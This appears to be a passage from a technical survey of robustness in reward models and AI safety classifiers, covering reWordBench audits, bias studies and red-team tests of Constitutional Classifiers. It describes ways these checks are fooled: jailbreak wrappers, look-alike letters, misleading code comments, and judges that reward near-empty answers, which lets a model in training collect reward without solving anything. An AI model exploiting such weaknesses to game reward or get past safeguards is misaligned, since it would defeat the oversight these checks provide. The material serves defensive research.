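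Deciding which differences are irrelevant is a value judgement. A name can suggest someone's sex, religion or ethnic background. These shouldn't affect a verdict on embezzlement, but someone helping the victim of an assault might reasonably consider the victim's ethnic background when deciding whether to ask about a racist motive. A model that ignored age would treat a ten-year-old thief like an adult. If a developer builds the wrong symmetry into a model, no amount of preference data can teach it an exception.

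Even the order of answers sometimes matters. Yoon and colleagues point out that "None of the above" doesn't make sense at the top of a list of options. They therefore run both an ordinary and an order-invariant model and use the answer from the more confident one, slightly favoring the ordinary model.

### Edits within a response

Exact order symmetry doesn't protect against edits within a response. In the earlier example, the two responses scored 1.2 and 0.4. If adding a flattering phrase to the worse response raises its score by 1.0, the model wrongly ranks that response higher, by 1.4 to 1.2, in either order.

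RewardBench includes four sets of pairs in which the worse response is designed to look appealing. With PINE, the accuracy of Llama-3 70B rose by 2 to 3 points on two of these sets and fell by 4 to 6 points on the others. On the hardest set, it fell from 32.8% to 28.7%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reward models that score responses separately can have similar weaknesses, and a 2026 study of five reward models found persistent biases. The symmetry can even help an attacker, because a phrase that raises a response's score works equally well in either position.

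## Audits of released reward models

Researchers have audited released reward models by editing pairs of responses in ways that shouldn't affect which one is better, then counting how many correct rankings become wrong. Other audits look for fixed biases, such as a preference for responses that agree with the user.

### Twenty-eight transformations

In RewardBench, every prompt comes with a better and a worse response. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to these pairs, in three groups:

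- Nine *controlled* transformations use fixed templates. They add quotation marks, spaces or irrelevant text, for example, or encode the prompt in a simple cipher.
- Ten *naturalistic* transformations imitate the noise of ordinary use, such as paraphrases, typing errors, missing words, look-alike letters from other alphabets, and text that software has translated into Spanish and back.
- Nine *targeted* transformations apply to one subject. They rename the variables in a program, add misleading comments to it, swap the formats of two mathematical answers, or wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt (a text meant to make a language model ignore its safety training).

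Wu and colleagues measured the drop in ranking accuracy, which is the accuracy on the original pairs minus the accuracy on the transformed ones. They preferred this to measuring changes in the scores because some edits affect quality. For example, a response inside ten pairs of quotation marks looks worse, so a lower score is reasonable, but if both responses get the same quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

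The audit covered ten of the highest-ranked public models on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven score each response separately, and three are generative judges that read both responses and choose one. The table gives each model's drop in percentage points for four of the transformations. For "copied response", the prompt also contains the better response, with an instruction to ignore it.

| Model | Typing errors | Copied response | Swapped answer formats | Misleading code comments |
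|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 6 | 28 | 13 | 86 |
| GRM, 8B | 8 | 34 | 6 | 63 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 4 | 9 | 23 | 71 |
| URM, 8B | 0 | 43 | 8 | 71 |
| QRM, 8B | −6 | 3 | 2 | 52 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 7 | 9 | −1 | 40 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 17 | 15 | 19 | 41 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B (judge) | 3 | 13 | 15 | 76 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B (judge) | 2 | 14 | 15 | 57 |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B (judge) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 35 |

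Part of the tested models' accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs came from a shortcut, recognising the box around the final answer. In these pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. Across the models, scores tended to fall for correct solutions that lost their box and rise for wrong ones that gained it.

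All the models were brittle, regardless of size or how they judged responses, but they were not all brittle to the same edits. The larger Skywork-Critic judge has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, but lost just as much accuracy when the formats changed. The smaller GRM model lost at most 2 points on any of the four jailbreak prompts, while the larger one lost 31 to 50. Among the seven models that score responses separately, the most accurate model on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

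Some of the edits are invisible to a person. Replacing letters with look-alikes reduced the larger GRM model's accuracy from 90% to 51%, which is close to guessing. A Cyrillic "е" looks the same as a Latin "e", but the tokeniser turns it into different tokens, so the network receives a very different input. The design of the input stage probably matters here, although the audit didn't compare tokenisers.

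A model's accuracy may drop only slightly because it was low to begin with. QRM lost only 2 points when the answer formats changed, but it had ranked just 55% of the original mathematics pairs correctly.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more robust without changing its architecture. Their training data gave each response y a rating s, and they had a language model write a paraphrase ỹ of each response. They then trained the reward model r to minimise the average of

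(r(x,y) − s)² + α(r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ))²

where α controls the strength of the second term and was usually 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 3 and the model gives it 3.2 but gives its paraphrase 2.4. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4, so training mostly pulls the two scores together. For comparison, the researchers trained another model that treated the paraphrases as additional examples with the same ratings.

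| RewardBench subset | Training | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | paraphrases as extra data | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | paraphrase penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | paraphrases as extra data | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | paraphrase penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
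| | paraphrases as extra data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | paraphrase penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | paraphrases as extra data | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | paraphrase penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalty gave the smallest drop in accuracy from the original to the transformed pairs on every subset. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, it cut the drop from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues regard the transformed pairs as the better guide to quality, since shortcuts such as the boxed answer inflate the original scores. The penalty improved accuracy on the transformed pairs in three of the four subsets.

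On Safety, the penalty made the drop in accuracy smaller, but it also lowered accuracy on the transformed pairs to 73.1%, compared with 75.3% after standard training. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no examples written specifically for safety. However, the data contained none for mathematics or code either, and the penalty helped there.

The benefit extended to edits the model had not seen in training. On Chat Hard, the average drop for transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop for paraphrases hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. The penalty may work by making the score less sensitive to all kinds of change. If the model had mainly learned which wordings mean the same thing, we would expect paraphrases to show the larger improvement.

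To test whether the more robust model was also more useful, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. A judge model preferred responses chosen with the penalised reward model in up to 59% of cases. When they compared only responses of almost equal length, the figure was 52% to 58%, depending on the test, with at most 250 comparisons in each. The lowest figure could easily be due to chance. The same language model, Llama-3-70B, also wrote the training paraphrases and judged the results, so its preferences may have affected both.

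### Pairs that differ in one quality

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model to ignore differences in wording. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that also aims to teach the model to respond to differences in quality. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

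Crome also adds pairs that should tie. It takes two answers and puts them under an unrelated question, where neither is of any use. For these pairs, the training loss is

−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. A model that rewards length or confident formatting regardless of the question would give the two answers different scores, and training corrects this without anyone having to list such features in advance. The tie label isn't always right, though. If one of the irrelevant answers is insulting and the other polite, the polite one is still better.

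Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. They reconstructed reWordBench from its description because Wu and colleagues had not yet released it. In the main experiment, which used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model that compares answers in pairs, Crome was the most accurate on 21 of the 23 transformations tested. The table shows another run, in which a smaller language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the training pairs.

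| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 25.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20.3% |

Crome was more accurate than RRM on both benchmarks, but it lost almost as large a share of its accuracy under the transformations. The main experiment gave a similar result, with losses of 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM. Crome therefore seems to improve the reward model's overall accuracy more than its robustness, whereas the paraphrase penalty reduced the drop partly by lowering the original accuracy.

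Some of Crome's advantage may come from what the language model that generates its training pairs has already learned about answer quality. Partly to test this, the researchers replaced the original model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Gemma-3-27B, and RewardBench accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2%. That removed about half of Crome's lead over RRM, so what the generating model has learned seems to matter. Even Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model trained on its pairs.

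### Keeping scores centred on zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, changed the loss instead of the data. In an explicit reward model, the score is

r = ‖u‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ‖u‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the last layer's weight vector and the hidden representation, and ψ is the angle between them. Hong and colleagues found that ‖u‖ stays close to 1 throughout training. The model therefore has to widen the gap between two scores by changing the hidden representations, and they argue that the growing spread in the lengths of these vectors is the main reason why reward models fail on unfamiliar inputs.

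Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplied by a small weight λ. If a batch contains one pair with scores of 5 and −1, the average is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Scores of 3 and −3 have the same gap but incur no penalty, because their average is zero.

This example suggests that the penalty works differently from the paper's explanation, which says that it pushes each score towards zero in proportion to its own size. Differentiating the squared average gives every response in the batch the same push. What the penalty discourages is a pair whose two scores are both high or both low. For random batches of B pairs, its expected value is

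λ(μ² + v/B)

where μ and v are the mean and variance, across pairs, of the average of a pair's two scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores and leaves this average free, so the penalty fixes something that ordinary training doesn't control. Hong and colleagues did measure a much narrower spread of vector lengths with the penalty, including on unfamiliar prompts and responses.

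They tested the idea using another reward model in place of human judgement. They measured agreement with that model by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With ordinary training, a 3-billion-parameter model's agreement fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the responses also came from unfamiliar language models. The penalty gave the best agreement in all four tests, which combined familiar and new prompts with familiar and new sources of responses. A loss designed to exaggerate the spread did worse than ordinary training, as the explanation predicts, but so did a loss that removed the influence of the scores' size.

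On RM-Bench, a public benchmark with three levels of difficulty, the penalty moved accuracy from easy pairs to hard ones:

| Weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy stayed the same. Trading accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard pairs may still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard pairs predicts how good the trained language model will be, while accuracy on easy pairs barely does. The model with λ = 0 was released by another team, so its training may have differed in other ways, but the trend is just as clear among the other three models.

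Language models trained against the reward model with λ = 0.001 wrote responses 39% shorter than those trained against the released version. Their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. Hong and colleagues describe this gain of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% increase, which is correct in relative terms. The clearer benefit was that the language models no longer gained reward by writing longer responses.

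### Biases in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues looked for specific biases in five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They found every bias, though not always in the expected direction.

Some corrections for length bias, for example, went too far. The researchers collected short correct solutions to school mathematics problems (averaging 171 words), long correct solutions (477 words) and incorrect solutions (184 words). An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, favoured the long solutions. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove this bias, penalised the long solutions and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

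The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with an admission of doubt reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included a note of doubt. Training against such a model would encourage a language model to sound confident even when it is wrong.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. Ideally, a model would favor the suggestion if and only if it was correct.

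| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The audit also found effects of answer position and a weaker sensitivity to style. Scores rose or fell slightly with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model.

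Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the hidden representations of, say, long answers and short answers, and took the difference as the direction p (scaled to length 1) that represents length. They then removed this direction from each hidden representation h:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

When the last layer is linear, this is the same as replacing its weights u with u − (u·p)p. For example, if u is (2, 1) and p is (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1), and the score no longer depends on the first number in the layer's input. The change makes the last layer exactly invariant, but only to whatever the direction p captures.

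The method reduced length and uncertainty biases, and in some models position bias. Removing all three directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The method did not solve sycophancy, because removing a direction for agreement also made the models favor agreement less when the user was right. Fein and colleagues expect sensitivity to style to be hard to remove this way too, because it is mixed up with the content of the response.

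### Judges that reward empty answers

Generative judges can fail on much cruder inputs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests judges that decide whether to reward a solution by comparing it with a reference answer. Very short inputs that contained no solution could get a positive verdict. According to a survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), false positive rates reached 80% to 90% for some inputs, and the problem affected both proprietary and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Qwen2.5-72B. Newer judges may do better, but a language model in training would only have to produce one such input by chance to collect rewards without solving anything.

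Here too, the fix was to change the training data. The researchers trained a judge on 180,000 examples, including artificial ones of this kind, and report that this substantially reduced the problem. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also reduced false positives significantly, but asking the judge to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Using a larger judge didn't reliably help either, and mid-sized judges sometimes combined accuracy and robustness better than larger ones.

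### Sensitivity to real differences

A reward model that gives every response a score of 5 would pass any test of invariance, with no drop on reWordBench and no paraphrase penalty. But it would be useless, because its ranking accuracy would be 50% before and after every transformation. Wu and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside the drop, and describe their benchmark as a complement to sensitivity tests, which check that the score changes when an edit changes the meaning.

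Both tests are necessary because a less extreme model can have the same fault. For example, a model that keeps its ranking after 95% of paraphrases is not robust if it also keeps its ranking after 80% of edits that introduce a serious error into the better response. Accuracy on ordinary pairs may not reveal this fault, because the two responses usually differ in many ways and a model can choose correctly without detecting the error that matters.

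Removing a feature from a reward model can destroy useful information, as Fein and colleagues found in experiments with statements of confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence level each model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether the answer was correct. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama 8B.

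Crome trains for both properties, and Srivastava and colleagues tested what happens without the tied pairs. Every version with tied pairs did better than the version that only learned to notice differences in quality. The most useful kind of tie depended partly on the test. Ties made from unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style.

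### Architecture and training in released models

The ten models in Wu and colleagues' audit differ in base model, size, data and training method, so we can't attribute their different weaknesses to architecture. The five models in the 2026 audit allow a slightly better comparison, because the three Skywork models share a training procedure. At 8 billion parameters, changing the base model from Qwen to Llama raised the rate of siding with wrong suggestions from 23.7% to 30.8%. The AllenAI model also uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model but had different training, and its rate was 58.3%. In this small sample, training seems to have mattered more than the base model. (The comparison is approximate, since each model had its own set of questions.)

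The difference between Qwen and Llama isn't clearly architectural, since both are transformers and they also differ in their pretraining data and tokenisers. DeBERTa's design is more distinctive because each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, but the DeBERTa reward model is also older, smaller and trained on different data.

The repairs kept the architecture fixed and changed only the data or the loss, yet accuracy on transformed or difficult pairs changed by up to about 8 percentage points. A difference of that size between two released models is therefore not evidence that one has a better architecture. To compare architectures, researchers would have to train them on the same preference pairs and apply the same transformations to each, as the experiments on explicit and implicit models did for the last step of the calculation.

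## Tests of safety classifiers

Most released reward models are large transformers that take a prompt and one or two responses as input. Safety classifiers vary more. Some are a hundred times smaller than others, some process only part of a conversation, and some take another model's hidden representations as input instead of text.

### Encoders, fine-tuned language models and probes

Safety classifiers commonly use one of three designs. The first is a small encoder, in which each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested two encoders with 86 million parameters each. The second is a fine-tuned language model, which is much larger and in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Leong's examples were Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma, with 9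 billion. The third is a probe, which takes as input the hidden representations of the model it protects. It has few parameters of its own, and its context is whatever text that model has processed and generated so far.

A developer can give an encoder or a language model the prompt, the response or both, and this choice can matter as much as the network's design.

### How one letter can change eight tokens

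Most language models split text into tokens with a method such as byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tiny vocabulary of all the single letters and the longer pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution".

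With this vocabulary, the word "revolution" is one token. If someone types "revolutian", two of the longer pieces don't fit, and the shortest possible split is re-v-ol-u-t-i-a-n. One wrong letter has replaced one token with eight and moved every later token seven places to the right. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of pieces, so a misspelt word usually breaks into fewer parts, but the edit still affects more than one token.

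In ordinary guard models, the effect of a single-character edit spreads beyond that character before the network processes the input, which is one reason LipsLev's guarantees for such edits don't carry over to these models.

### Training on varied splits

The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways. The tiny vocabulary allows nine splits of "revolution", from the whole word to ten separate letters, but a tokeniser normally uses only one. Steger and colleagues tested whether training on randomly varied splits makes a model less sensitive to which split is used.

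Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. After ordinary training, it answered 94.0% correctly. Splitting tokens in the test questions at random lowered accuracy by 29.8 points, and a search for the most damaging splits lowered it to 6.1%. When the training questions had about one random extra split for every two tokens, random splits in the test lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training of this kind also raised accuracy under the search to 69.6%. It didn't reduce accuracy on questions with ordinary splits, and it adds no computation when the model is in use.

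Varied splits helped most when used in fine-tuning. Using them only in pretraining gave a 50-million-parameter model mild protection. Without any training, putting ten examples with varied splits in an 8-billion-parameter model's prompt raised its accuracy on randomly split spelling questions from about 72% to 81%. However, the gains on general question sets were small.

Steger and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a new split can change the output of a one-layer transformer. Averaged over inputs, the worst change is at most

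γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d−1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

Here k is the number of token edits that separate the new tokenization from the usual one. W contains the weights that turn tokens into vectors, d is the length of those vectors, and C₁C₂ is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the attention layer. The theorem assumes that the vectors are bounded. Because of the square root, quadrupling k only doubles the bound. For d = 512, the factor (d/(d−1))² is about 1.004, so it hardly matters.

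The theorem covers only different splits of the same text, so it gives no guarantee against misspellings. Its formula also applies to models trained in the ordinary way. Training on varied splits can lower the limit only if it leads to smaller weights or less sensitive attention. There is some evidence that it does, since the representations of different splits of the same word were closer together after such training.

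All these experiments used question answering, not safety classification. The figure of 6.1% also overstates the danger to a guard model that splits incoming text itself, because users can't choose the split. Training on varied splits could plausibly be more useful against misspellings, which break words into unusual pieces, because the model would already have learned from many such pieces. Confirming this would take a test on misspelt text.

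### Classifiers that read characters or bytes

Some toxicity classifiers avoid fixed tokens altogether. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) describes a small convolutional network that reads the characters of each word and passes the result to a transformer. The researchers trained both parts to restore deliberately garbled words. The surrounding words help because the same spelling can be an ordinary word in one sentence and a disguised insult in another. However, developers have to know in advance which kinds of garbling to train on.

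*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that reads raw bytes. Google's Jigsaw unit deployed it in its public service for scoring toxic comments. At each position, the network summarises blocks of one to four bytes, scores each block and averages the summaries, weighted by score. This lets it learn its own word pieces. Replacing one byte changes only the pieces nearby, but inserting one moves all the later text into different blocks, because the blocks start at fixed intervals. A small convolution before this step probably softens the change.

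The table shows results on real comments in 12 languages, where a score of 1 would be perfect.

| Model | Input | Parameters | Average score | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | tokens | 235 million | 0.840 | 0.982 |
| mT5, small | tokens | 148 million | 0.878 | 0.969 |
| mT5, base | tokens | 278 million | 0.906 | 0.973 |
| Byte model | bytes | 102 million | 0.910 | 0.977 |
| Larger byte model | bytes | 268 million | 0.919 | 0.977 |

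The smaller byte model had a slightly higher average score than a token model almost three times its size, though BERT did best in English. Lees and colleagues report that the byte models also matched or outperformed the others on disguised comments. But reading bytes may not be the reason for their advantage, because the models had different pretraining data. BERT was pretrained on online comments, mT5 on web pages, and the byte models on both.

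Small token-based classifiers still misclassify disguised text. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned encoder misclassified 27% to 36% of examples, depending on the type of disguise, and attributes some of these errors to disrupted token boundaries.

### Judging the whole exchange

Reading text character by character keeps the effect of an edit local, but a safety classifier sometimes needs more context. For example, it can't judge the answer "Yes, that dose is safe" without the question. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's classifiers, which the company trains on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

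The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for responses, which didn't see the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that repeatedly evaluates the response together with the prompt while the language model is still writing. They later reduced the computation this required, first with a two-stage system and then with a probe.

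Paid testers tried to get past each system. In the table, a failure means that a single method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Failures found | Failures per million attempts | Relative cost | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
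| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the failure rate of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally robust and every attempt were independent, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The three systems that judge the whole exchange had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. However, the later systems also used newer models, and the test questions and payments changed between tests.

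The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context either. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check responses than the earlier system did, which is why it needed 50% more compute. It also protected Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think this mattered much. Context is favoured as the explanation by the fact that the researchers reused a classifier built to judge prompts, with no special training, and showing it the response as well was enough to make it useful for the new task.

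The exchange classifier evaluates the whole exchange, whereas PatchGuard relied on small receptive fields. An attacker can therefore influence the classifier's output from anywhere in the conversation, but the classifier can detect harm that is evident only from the prompt and response together.

### Cheaper screening with a probe

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the language model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare this increase with their final refusal rate of 0.05%. However, the version of the original system in their tests had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement from the new design is much smaller than that comparison suggests.

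The savings in compute are much clearer. In the two-stage system, a small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one that uses three times as much compute. If a check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the larger one makes the final decision. Much of the remaining saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

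The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the hidden representations of all the language model's layers. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores with nearly equal weights.

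The probe has to score unfinished responses, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmless opening leads to a harmful answer in half the training examples, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Explicit reward models have a similar problem with unfinished responses. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and weighted each position in the loss by e^z, where z is this average. If z is −3 at five positions in the harmless opening and 2 at a later position, the later one gets about 97% of the weight, so the opening has little effect on the loss. Averaging also keeps one unusual token from dominating the score.

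On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe did almost as well as the larger text classifier, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. The probe and a text classifier also had less overlap in their mistakes than two text classifiers did, so combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

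### Probes compared with guard models

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tests a probe called HERALD that classifies only prompts, using the hidden representation of the last token at every layer. For each layer, the researchers find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts and measure how closely the representation aligns with it. For harmful prompts, this value tends to rise from layer to layer. A network with 288 parameters classifies the prompt using seven numbers that summarise the rise, including its size, steadiness and starting layer. The stored directions take up 262 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a guard model with 7 billion parameters.

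The researchers compared HERALD with four public guard models, identified only by letter in the results. The table gives F1 scores for three of the eight benchmarks and the average over all eight.

| Classifier | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2 7B | 98.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 89.4 |
| HERALD on Llama 8B | 95.8 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 86.3 |
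| HERALD on Mistral 7B | 94.3 | 63.6 | 68.4 | 86.3 |
| HERALD on Qwen3 8B | 92.1 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 84.7 |
| Guard A | 66.1 | 52.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Guard B | 58.3 | 66.4 | 75.9 | 71.4 |
| Guard C | 96.9 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 84.4 |
| Guard D | 96.4 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |

Guard D, the best guard model, averages 90.3 across its eight published scores, which puts it slightly ahead of HERALD on OLMo2 unless one of those scores is a misprint. The paper gives Guard D's average as 87.8, which would put HERALD first. In the paper's results, HERALD beats every guard on WildJailbreak only with OLMo2, although the paper claims it does so with all four language models. HERALD is still impressive for its size, since it comes within a point of a complete guard model with almost no extra computation.

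HERALD's design might also reduce the number of training examples needed, because it is hard to overfit with only seven numbers. With 100 examples, it scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than a simple classifier on the language model's first layer, depending on the model. This gain is modest compared with the factors in the proofs about locality and weight sharing.

### Noticing that inputs have changed

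A classifier's accuracy can fall as people's messages change, and its operators may not notice, because correct labels rarely arrive in real time. Leong tested a monitor that needs only the classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 scores with 100 earlier ones, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest are, the statistic is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold calibrated on unchanged traffic.

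Leong fed each classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts that mix languages. A monitor checked the classifier's scores for this change, using windows of 100 or 200 scores. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm only after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. With the 100-score window, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average.

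Paraphrases triggered the alarm after about 28 and 35 prompts for the two encoders, and after 70 and 86 for the two language models. This doesn't show that encoders are easier to monitor in general, because the language models are about a hundred times larger and had different training data, and for one other kind of change, an encoder was the slowest of the four to trigger the alarm.

The new prompts were also mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so the monitor may have detected a rise in harmful requests, which a perfectly accurate classifier would also show. Leong stresses that the test doesn't measure falling accuracy. In one condition, the test software cut long texts to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. In those examples, the monitor was reacting only to the surrounding harmless text.

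False alarms could be a nuisance on a large service. The monitor raised them in 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams, which would mean roughly 40 to 190 a day for a service that handles a million prompts daily. For one encoder, more varied harmless traffic multiplied the rate by 5.4 until Leong recalibrated the threshold. Gradual changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor detected a change only when it affected about 20% of the traffic, while methods that add up small deviations over time detected a change of 4%, after more than 900 prompts.

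Responding to an alarm is also difficult. Leong tried giving more weight to old calibration examples that resembled the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, the hidden representations of old and new inputs were so easy to tell apart that every old example got the same minimal weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers helped in the cases tested.

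### Comparisons that vary only the architecture

None of these studies trained complete safety classifiers that differed only in architecture. Anthropic's systems differ in context and model size, the byte and token models differ in pretraining data, and Leong's encoders and language models differ in size and training.

The closest comparison is a small experiment in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which fed the values that HERALD computes at each layer of a language model to three small networks. With OLMo2, the average F1 score was 88.4 for a fully connected network, 88.9 for a recurrent one, and 88.8 for a convolutional one whose filters covered three neighbouring layers. The convolutional network beat the fully connected one by 0.4 points with each of the three language models tested, which is less than the 0.5 points the paper treats as statistically significant. HERALD's seven hand-designed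 numbers did better than all three networks, and changing the underlying language model changed F1 by up to 4.7 points.

The convolutional filters slid across the language model's layers, not the words of the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether locality would protect a classifier against a changed word.

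## Trained adversaries against Go programs

Researchers have trained adversaries against Go programs built on convolutional networks and against one built on a transformer. These experiments test more directly than the safety classifier studies whether a different architecture can withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

### How a Go program resembles a reward model

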